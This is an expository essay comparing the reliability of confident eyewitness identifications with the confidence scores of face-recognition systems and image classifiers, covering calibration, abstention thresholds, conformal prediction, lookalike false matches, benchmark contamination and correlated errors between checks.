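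Speed is least helpful when the innocent suspect is a lookalike, because evidence of a match builds quickly for his face too. *Fast, Sure, and Right?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,644 participants watched four videos and saw lineups with different kinds of fillers. When the innocent suspect strongly resembled the culprit, highly confident participants were overconfident unless the fillers were also very similar to the suspect. Better fillers particularly improved the calibration of fast, confident decisions. So a quick, certain identification of a man police found through a face search deserves less trust than the general figures suggest, unless the fillers also look very much like him.

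Speed may also be a poor guide to accuracy when people compare photographs. *Masked face matching benefits from isolated facial features* found no consistent link between response time and accuracy for masked faces, and in one of its two experiments people were faster when they were wrong.

### How good the witness is with faces

The Cambridge Face Memory Test measures how well someone learns and recognizes unfamiliar faces. People memorize six faces and then try to pick them out from similar ones in 72 increasingly difficult trials. Grabman and colleagues gave participants this test after the lineups.

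Among participants who were 100% confident, those slightly above average at recognizing faces were right roughly 90% of the time, and those slightly below average were right nearly 60% of the time. These figures again count identifications of fillers as errors. The same conversion as before gives about 98% and 90% for identifications of suspects. The drop is worrying because it happens near the middle of the range of ability, so the unreliable group includes many ordinary people who have no reason to think they are bad with faces.

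In *Investigating the Reliability of Those Who Provide (and Those Who Interpret) Eyewitness Confidence Statements*, Grabman (2019) found that weaker recognizers also made more confident errors outside lineups, when trying to recognize actors from the television series *Game of Thrones*.

Weak face recognizers' confidence might be less well calibrated because their memories are poorer or because they are worse at judging those memories. Gettleman, in *A Decision Processes Account of the Differences in the Eyewitness Confidence-Accuracy Relationship*, separated the two explanations by varying how long people saw the faces and how long they waited before identifying them, so that strong and weak recognizers were equally accurate. The strong recognizers' confidence was still better calibrated. Giving a weak recognizer a better view may therefore not make their confidence as trustworthy as a strong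 recognizer's.

Recognition ability also affects errors in identifying people of another race. Dodson describes work by Wan and colleagues in which strong recognizers had almost no extra difficulty with faces of another race, while weak ones had substantial difficulty. Knowing how well a witness recognizes faces is therefore more useful to an overseer than knowing that the witness and the suspect are of different races.

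*The importance of decision bias for predicting eyewitness lineup choices* describes the Lineup Skills Test, which measures how readily someone picks a face when the right one is absent, something a memory test doesn't measure. People see pairs of faces, and in some pairs both faces are new, so any choice is a mistake. Scores predicted mistaken picks from lineups without the culprit better than they predicted correct picks from lineups that included the culprit. That makes the test promising for police, whose main worry is that a witness will pick an innocent suspect. But a score describes the witness in general, and even a careful witness with an excellent memory for faces can confidently pick an innocent person who looks almost exactly like the culprit.

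### What witnesses say about their choice

*The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses* (Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson, 2022) used machine learning and found that witnesses' verbal statements helped predict accuracy even when their numerical confidence and decision time were already known. Statements from strong face recognizers were more informative than those from weak ones, so this signal too is least useful for the witnesses who make confident errors most often.

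In *Beyond the confidence-accuracy relation*, Ayala, Smith and Wells (2025) combined witnesses' confidence, speed and language to predict accuracy. Each helped independently, for both identifications and rejections, and using all three worked best. Accurate witnesses tended to describe an absolute judgment, in which they compared a face with their memory, while inaccurate witnesses tended to describe comparing the faces with each other. Jennifer Thompson described the faces comparatively at the live lineup when she said that Ronald Cotton "looks the most like him". They also found that sequential lineups, which were originally invented to encourage absolute judgments, did not make witnesses more likely to use them.

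People who evaluate witnesses don't always use this information well. *Eyewitness Identifications and Assessments of Them* (2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Bristol, reanalyzed more than 58,000 identifications and found that confident and rapid ones were consistently over 90% accurate. For the thesis, people also watched videos of witnesses making identifications. These viewers paid attention to how confident and quick the witnesses seemed, but they misjudged how hard the witnesses were trying to remember, and they could tell right identifications from wrong ones no better than chance.

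Evaluators' prior knowledge can also distort how they read a statement. In three experiments in Grabman's thesis, people who knew which lineup member was the suspect systematically misinterpreted how certain the witness meant to be. Detectives almost always have this information, so one argument for using software is that it can be given only the witness's words.

*Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes a tool that sorts statements into high, medium and low confidence. It matched the confidence of 4,541 adult witnesses 71% of the time, about as well as trained people did. In one scenario, witnesses whose statements it rated as high confidence were right nearly 90% of the time, and those rated low were right about half the time. The tool classifies confidence, not accuracy, so police who trusted every high-confidence statement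 in that scenario would rely on a mistaken witness more than one time in ten.

People judge a confident witness as less likely to be right if the witness mentions a feature ("I remember his eyes") than if the witness just reports recognition ("I remember him"). Lauren Kelso, Grabman and colleagues developed an AI tool that estimates an identification's accuracy. In *Does Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistance Mitigate Biased Evaluations of Eyewitness Identifications?* (2024), they had 1,010 participants rate witness statements of both kinds. The tool's estimates removed the bias, but only in participants who found the tool very useful. All the identifications were correct, so the study couldn't show whether the tool helped anyone catch an error.

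Kelso (2024), in *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?*, tested this in a second experiment. Unlike the Bristol evaluators, participants without help could somewhat distinguish right identifications from wrong ones. The tool improved their judgments when witnesses gave a feature or a feeling of recognition as their reason, but made no difference when witnesses said that a face seemed familiar. Argueta and colleagues say this line of work shows that the tool predicts reliability more accurately than human evaluators alone. Kelso concludes only that people judge better with the tool than without it.

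The tool's estimates in the 2024 study also ranged only from 63% to 86%. An estimate of 63% may be a reason to look for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the witness is wrong. Kelso and colleagues built the tool on laboratory identifications, so they don't recommend that police adopt it yet.

### Checking a recognizer's answer

Engineers can look for similar signs in a recognizer. One is disagreement among networks trained separately on the same pictures. Suppose seven of ten networks label a picture "dog" and three label it "cat", each with 99% confidence. Averaging their outputs gives "dog" only about 70%. But because the networks learned from the same examples, all ten can easily make the same mistake, and then the average stays at 99%.

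In the results from Ovadia and colleagues described earlier, averaging ten networks reduced calibration error on distorted pictures. Those results cover answers at every level of confidence, so they don't show how many confident errors averaging would expose. In Lehmann and colleagues' satellite test, averaging did not prevent the collapse under the heaviest cloud. For face searches, *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* treats agreement on the top-ranked person as a sign that the person sought is in the gallery. This addresses searches for people who aren't in the gallery, which cause most false matches, though a close enough lookalike could also produce agreement.

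A check that takes less computation is to run one recognizer on slightly altered copies of the picture, such as a mirrored or cropped version, and see whether the answer changes. Bahat and Shakhnarovich did this in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) and trained a second classifier to predict errors from the pattern of answers. They looked for errors of all kinds, not specifically confident ones. The check suits errors that depend on how the picture was framed or lit, but it does little to catch a mistaken match to a lookalike, who still resembles the culprit in the altered copies.

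Measuring image quality is most useful when the recognizer fails to lower its confidence for bad pictures. In Ferdous's food experiment, the model's written confidence stayed high on severely darkened photographs, most of which it got wrong. Measuring brightness would have flagged all of these photographs. Face matchers already tend to give poor images low similarity scores, so for them a quality score mostly explains missed matches. NIST found that false positives occur even between pristine photographs, and a quality score would not flag these errors.

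Another possible signal is the gap between the scores of the first and second candidates. This adds little for a classifier, because softmax confidence already reflects how far the top class leads the others, but it could add more in a face search. If the gallery doesn't contain the right person, the list holds only lookalikes, and the top two scores are usually very close. In such a gallery of 24,000 unrelated faces whose scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between the top two is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and it exceeds a full standard deviation in only about one search in a hundred. A true match would often lead the second candidate by much more.

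That calculation covers all searches where the right person isn't in the gallery. Large gaps would be more common among false matches that also pass a strict threshold, because the threshold selects unusually good lookalikes. The bell curve also leaves out the brothers and twins in real galleries. Real galleries also contain several photographs of the same person. Two old booking photographs of the right man could rank first and second with almost equal scores, so the software should measure the gap between different people.

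Engineers can also train a predictor on a recognizer's past successes and failures. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière and colleagues (2019) trained an additional network to estimate the probability that a classifier assigned to the correct label. If a classifier gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 10% for a picture of a cat, its confidence is 90%, but the additional network is trained to output 10%. They reported that this estimate detected errors better than ordinary confidence did, again counting errors of all kinds.

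A later comparison, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested learned predictors and other methods across several causes of failure and found that plain softmax confidence performed best overall. Softmax confidence can't flag errors that already have high softmax confidence, but the result means an overseer shouldn't assume a more elaborate signal is better until someone has tested it on the recognizer in use.

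Confident errors are also scarce, which makes them hard to learn from. If a company checks 10,000 answers, of which half are confident, and 1% of the confident answers are wrong, the predictor has only 50 examples of the failure that matters most. If most of those come from one bad camera, the predictor could learn to recognize that camera and miss errors with other causes.

Researchers could make all these results more useful by keeping only the answers above the confidence threshold and measuring how well the signal separates right from wrong answers within that group. Seale-Carlisle and colleagues did this with decision times.

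### When to withhold an answer

An overseer who can't correct an answer can still decline to act on it. Abstention means that a system gives no answer or passes the case to a person. The basic rule uses a score *s* and a threshold *t*:

act if *s* ≥ *t*; otherwise abstain

Changing *t* moves the overseer along the risk-coverage curve. Where to set it depends on the costs. If checking a case costs *c*, acting on a wrong answer costs *L*, and *p* is the probability that the answer is right, acting without a check has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*. It is cheaper than checking if

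*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

Suppose checking a face match takes an officer one hour, and a police force considers the harm from acting on a false match equal to 50 hours of work. The force should then act without a check only if the match is more than 98% likely to be right. This assumes that the check would catch a false match, and that the percentage is a real probability rather than a similarity score.

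Confident false matches pass a confidence threshold *t*, and raising *t* enough to exclude them can mean abstaining from many correct answers first. A second signal can help if it doesn't just duplicate confidence. The rule is then to act only if both scores are high enough. For a witness, that could mean relying on an identification only if it was both certain and quick.

The force also needs evidence that the rule works. Suppose it fixes its thresholds, checks 200 new matches that pass them, and finds that 4 are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could easily be higher. With 95% confidence, it is below about 4.5%. That limit applies to future matches of the same kind, but it can't be used to identify which of them will be wrong.

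### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction lets a classifier abstain partially by giving a set of labels instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the right label. It works with almost any classifier, even a badly calibrated one.

Engineers start with *n* labeled pictures that they did not use for training. For each, they calculate how badly the classifier did, for example as one minus the share it gave to the right label. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position *k*, where α is the share of misses they will tolerate:

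*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For a new picture, the set contains every label whose own score is no higher than that value.

For the cat, chicken and dog classifier, with 19 labeled pictures and a tolerance of 10%, *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.75, the system keeps every label with a share of at least 25%.

| New picture | Cat | Chicken | Dog | Set of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
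| A | 21% | 69% | 10% | Chicken |
| B | 48% | 10% | 42% | Cat, dog |
| C (a blurred cat) | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% | Dog |

If the new picture comes from the same source as the 19, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among the 20 scores. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, and whenever it is, the set includes the right label. This guarantees that the set includes the right label at least 90% of the time.

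Picture C is one of the other cases. Its set contains only one label, which is wrong, yet the set looks as decisive as the one for picture A. This is consistent with the guarantee of conformal prediction, which allows for such misses but can't be used to predict where they will occur.

The 90% is also an average over the different sets of labeled pictures that engineers could draw. With only 19 labeled pictures, there is about a one-in-twenty chance that the threshold will cover 77% or fewer of new pictures. With 999, there is the same chance that it will cover about 88% or fewer.

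A more serious misunderstanding is that the overall coverage rate also applies to the sets with one label, which an overseer is most likely to act on. Suppose that out of 1,000 pictures, 300 get all three labels and 700 get one. The 300 full sets always include the right answer, so they raise the overall coverage even though they are uninformative. If that coverage is 90%, only 600 of the 700 single labels are right, or 86%.

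Coverage can also differ between conditions, as accuracy did in the earlier example of fog. A system with 90% coverage overall can have much lower coverage on pictures from a night camera than on those from a daytime camera, and its overall coverage falls if the share of night pictures grows. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating a separate threshold for each camera if they have enough labeled pictures from both, but they can't calibrate one for a condition that nobody anticipated.

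The method also assumes that a right label exists as often as it did in the calibration pictures. If those pictures all showed a cat, a chicken or a dog, the guarantee doesn't cover a picture of a bicycle, because every possible set of labels is wrong for it. In a face search, a conformal system calibrated only on people in the gallery could return a short list of names that includes the right person 90% of the time when that person is in the gallery. If the person isn't in the gallery, the list may still contain exactly one name.

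## Where the comparison between witness and recognizer holds and fails

When confident witnesses at well-run lineups pick a suspect, they are right about 97% of the time, so it is tempting to trust a face matcher's high score in the same way. That inference needs four premises:

1. Confidence is informative when it reflects match strength alone, meaning how well a face fits the stored memory or image.
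2. A recognizer's score reflects match strength in the same sense.
3. The overseer can tell whether the test met the required conditions.
4. An error rate measured on past cases carries over to the next one.

All four are partly true, but confident false matches can get through wherever one of them fails.

### Confidence and match strength

Pristine conditions keep outside influences, such as an officer's praise, from affecting a witness's confidence. But two people with the same impression of a face can still differ in confidence. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave 20 difficult pairs of photographs to 16 forensic examiners, who compare faces professionally, and 37 super-recognizers, who have exceptional natural ability. The groups were about equally accurate, but nearly a third of the super-recognizers' errors were highly confident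 claims that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no such errors, and they answered "inconclusive" 9% of the time, which super-recognizers almost never did.

Only seven of the pairs showed different people, so the examiners had at most 112 chances to make a confident false match, and their true rate of such errors could still be 2% or 3%. Even so, confidence seems to depend on a person's standards as well as on how strong the match is.

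Lookalikes are a harder problem because their match strength really is high. Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues (2022) found in *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations* that a modern face matcher gave pairs of lookalikes very high similarity scores, even though nothing had contaminated those scores. Match strength is a good guide only if innocent people rarely look much like the person sought, but a search of a large gallery picks out the ones who do.

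The two templates can still contain useful information that the similarity score leaves out. Rathgeb and colleagues trained a classifier on the differences between templates, using artificial lookalikes made by blending faces. It could be set to miss about 2.7% of real lookalikes while wrongly flagging 2.7% of true matches. Among 1,000 reported matches that included 50 lookalikes, it would flag about 49 of the lookalikes and 26 of the true matches. That is far better than an anomaly detector could do, but these lookalikes came from research collections. Lookalikes that a matcher picks from millions of faces could be much harder to catch, because the matcher picks them for how close their templates are.

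### What a recognizer's score measures

Networks' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones at least as well as people's confidence usually does. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) reports the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one as 77% to 88% for classifiers on ImageNet, and typically 60% to 75% for people on various other tasks. Because the tasks differ, we can't tell from these figures whether confidence is more informative in networks or in people, but they do show that a network's confidence can be informative.

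Pairs of faces that people find hard to match are somewhat more likely to be hard for machines too. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, tested six companies' face matchers on 700 pairs of photographs and compared each matcher's scores with how often people judged the same pairs correctly. The average correlation was 0.41 for same-person pairs and 0.27 for different-person pairs. *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* also found that a network's similarity scores for pairs of faces, including identical twins, correlated with people's ratings in six of its test conditions.

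Towler and colleagues found the reverse for pairs of different people. The networks tended to give higher scores to pairs that human judges found less alike, with an average correlation of −0.19. But the study used only seven such pairs, while Hancock and colleagues used 260, so a weak positive relationship seems more likely. Either way, a high score for two different people doesn't mean that a person would see a strong resemblance.

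Hancock and colleagues also altered photographs so that the person appeared to be another sex or race, and compared them with unaltered photographs of the same person. The most accurate matcher, which had made only six errors on the 700 ordinary pairs, still matched all the men altered to look female and 76% of the White men altered to look Black. These matches weren't exactly errors, since the underlying face was the same. But a witness would probably have rejected most of these pairs at once, so the matcher must weigh features very differently than a witness does.

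The comparison fails more seriously when a face is unrecognizable. A witness who saw only a blur usually knows it. Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) found in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* that face networks give similar templates to all sorts of unrecognizable faces, whether blurred, dark or partly covered. A blurred picture of one man therefore tends to score low against a clear picture of him but can score high against a bad picture of somebody else, because the similarity comes from the flaws in the pictures rather than the identity of the faces.

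A face recognizer can match a person even to an image with no discernible face, such as a blank crop. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) searched about two million identities for people who also appeared in a test collection. About a third of the 510 people flagged had matched a faceless image, although only 3% of the stored images were faceless. Thirty stored images accounted for 184 of the flags.

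### Knowing the conditions

An overseer can check the quality of the images in a face match much more easily than the quality of a witness's memory. Deng and colleagues measured how far each template was from the center of the unrecognizable group, and treated a pair as "unsure" if either picture was too close to it. This cut the error rate by 58% in a test on single images, with the threshold set to allow one false match in 100,000 comparisons. An agency that saves its images and settings can also rerun an old search, but no one can repeat a witness's first lineup.

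But an overseer can check only the conditions that someone has disclosed. British police search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs, for faces that match a suspect's. In December 2025, the British government published tests of the algorithm they used. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, at a lower accuracy setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At those rates, 1,000 searches for each group, all for people who weren't in the database, would produce false matches in fewer than one search for white people, 40 for Asian people and 55 for Black people.

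The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only about a week before the test results were published. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told her office earlier, despite its regular contact with the government and police. Police forces had an incentive to accept the bias. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the version known to be biased.

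Developers can also be wrong about their own test conditions. An accuracy test should use people who were not in the network's training data. The developers of one large training collection reported removing everyone who also appeared in IJB-C, a well-known test set, but Dai and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the people in IJB-C were still in the collection.

### Carrying an error rate forward

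Applying a past error rate to a new identification is easier to justify for a recognizer than for a witness. Engineers can test a face matcher on millions of pairs with known answers, and it will score the next pair in the same way. Researchers have to estimate a witness's error rate from other people, because each witness gives only one uncontaminated answer about a suspect.

Dai and colleagues show that even a very large test can overstate a network's accuracy. They started with 93,431 people, of whom about 89% appeared to be in the network's training data. With the threshold set to allow one false match in a million comparisons, the network missed 1.38% of true matches. After they removed those people, along with duplicates, and reset the threshold to allow the same rate of false matches, the network missed 19.14%, almost 14 times the earlier rate. Removing the same number of people at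 random made little difference.

The main reason is that training pushes apart the faces of people in the training data, including lookalikes. A test on those people therefore contains too few high-scoring false matches, and engineers set the threshold too low. The threshold was 0.34 with everyone included and 0.53 without the people from the training data. An agency that used 0.34 for people new to the network would get more false matches than the target of one in a million comparisons, though fewer than one in 10,000. The gap between the two thresholds may be somewhat exaggerated, because a few of the remaining "false matches" could be photos of one person filed under two names.

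Millions of comparisons also provide less evidence when many of them involve the same people. Each person in IJB-C appears in many comparisons, so someone who resembles many others can cause several false matches. Dai and colleagues estimate that, for measuring a false match rate of one in a million, its 15.6 million comparisons between different people are worth only about 2.7 million independent ones. The 15 false matches at that rate therefore provide about as much evidence as three independent ones.

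The error rate of a person who checks the matches doesn't carry over easily to other thresholds or matchers either. Edakoth and colleagues found that untrained reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that passed only a loose threshold, but 21% of those that passed a strict one. At the strict setting, the rate also varied nearly twofold among the four companies' matchers, even though the matchers were similarly accurate.

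### Errors that repeat

A witness who is bad with faces may endanger one or two innocent people, but a fault in a recognizer can recur wherever an agency uses it. According to the Home Office (2025), trained operators in every British police force used the same algorithm to search the national database. But engineers can correct such a fault for everyone at once, and police can rerun old searches to look for its victims.

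Buying recognizers from several companies gives only partial protection. In tests by Hancock and colleagues, different companies' matchers agreed with each other much more than with people about which pairs were difficult. The average correlations between matchers were 0.72 for same-person pairs and 0.57 for different-person pairs. Edakoth and colleagues examined the three highest-scoring false matches from each of four matchers at the strictest setting, and three of the pairs each appeared for two different matchers. Each matcher's false matches came from about two million pairs, so even one such overlap would be extremely unlikely if their errors were unrelated.

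Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, found the same pattern in commercial systems that classify facial expressions. On one set of photographs, three companies' systems were wrong 15.6%, 31.6% and 32.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 1.6% of the photographs, but they were all wrong on 6.6%. Upgrades to these and other commercial systems did little to reduce shared errors. When one company's system improved, cases that its two competitors had both got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct.

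Different face networks seem to learn much the same structure. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that searching one network's templates with another's found the right person only 2% of the time, but 97% of the time after a simple linear conversion.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. If some pictures are hard for all models, shared errors don't prove that the models copied each other or learned from the same data. The cause matters for explaining the errors, but whatever it is, a second model that makes the same errors won't help an overseer catch them.

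Language models share errors too, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among models from the same company and among larger models. Their confidence may be no more independent than their answers. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that a model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as its own. A different model can still be slightly better at catching a model's errors than the model itself. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models on listing what a picture contains. In one comparison, a second model caught 9 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors, while GPT-6.1 caught 6.

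Pairing a network with a person adds more variety than pairing it with another network. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and networks label 4,800 noisy photographs of animals and objects. They then estimated how strongly two judges' underlying confidence was correlated after allowing for the right answer. The correlation was about 0.7 for two people or two networks, but only about 0.4 for a person and a network. So two witnesses may also be less independent than they seem, even if they have never spoken.

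### Two checks on the same match

Suppose a face matcher produces 100 false matches in a year, and police act on a match only if two checks both accept it. Each check wrongly accepts 20% of false matches, close to the 21% for Edakoth and colleagues' reviewers at the strict setting. If the checks' errors are independent, the first check lets through 20 false matches and the second lets through 4 of those.

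Now suppose that 20 of the 100 false matches are close lookalikes and the other 80 are easy to tell apart. Each check accepts 80% of the lookalikes and 5% of the others, so it still accepts 20 in total. Then 13 false matches pass both checks, made up of 12.8 lookalikes (0.8 × 0.8 × 20) and 0.2 others (0.05 × 0.05 × 80).

| Face checks | False matches left if errors are independent | False matches left if lookalikes fool every check |
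|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 20 |
| Two | 4 | 13 |
| Three | 0.8 | 10 |

Neither check knows the other's answer in this example. Their errors overlap only because the same faces are hard for both. For two checks with the same error rate *p*, and a correlation *r* between their errors,

P(both wrong) = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *r* is 0.56. The correlations from Steyvers and colleagues describe underlying confidence instead of errors, but we can convert them if we assume bell curves. With a correlation of 0.7, as for two networks, about 11 false matches would get past both checks, and with 0.4, as for a person and a network, about 8 would. Those correlations come from pictures of objects, so they are only a rough guide for faces. They suggest that a person is a better second check than another network, but that even with a person, an overseer who multiplied the error rates would expect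 only half the true number of false matches.

The second check doesn't have to be as accurate as the first. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, averaged people's ratings of 84 pairs of faces with a network's scores. The network alone ranked a same-person pair above a different-person pair 94.7% of the time. Adding a person's ratings generally raised this figure if the person scored at least about 85.5% alone, and usually lowered it if the person scored much less. The risk is somewhat different when police act only on matches that pass both checks, because a weak reviewer can't add false matches but can still discard true ones. Edakoth and colleagues' reviewers accepted only 67% of the true matches they saw.

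A check that doesn't involve the face can be much more useful than another face check with the same error rate. If phone records wrongly supported 20% of the false matches, whether or not the person was a lookalike, using them as the second check would leave 4 false matches instead of 13. ID Tech reports that, according to Osorio's complaint in the Kentucky case, the police department's own policy treated a face match only as a lead that could not establish identity alone. Osorio's evidence that he hadn't been at the bank didn't depend on what he looked like.
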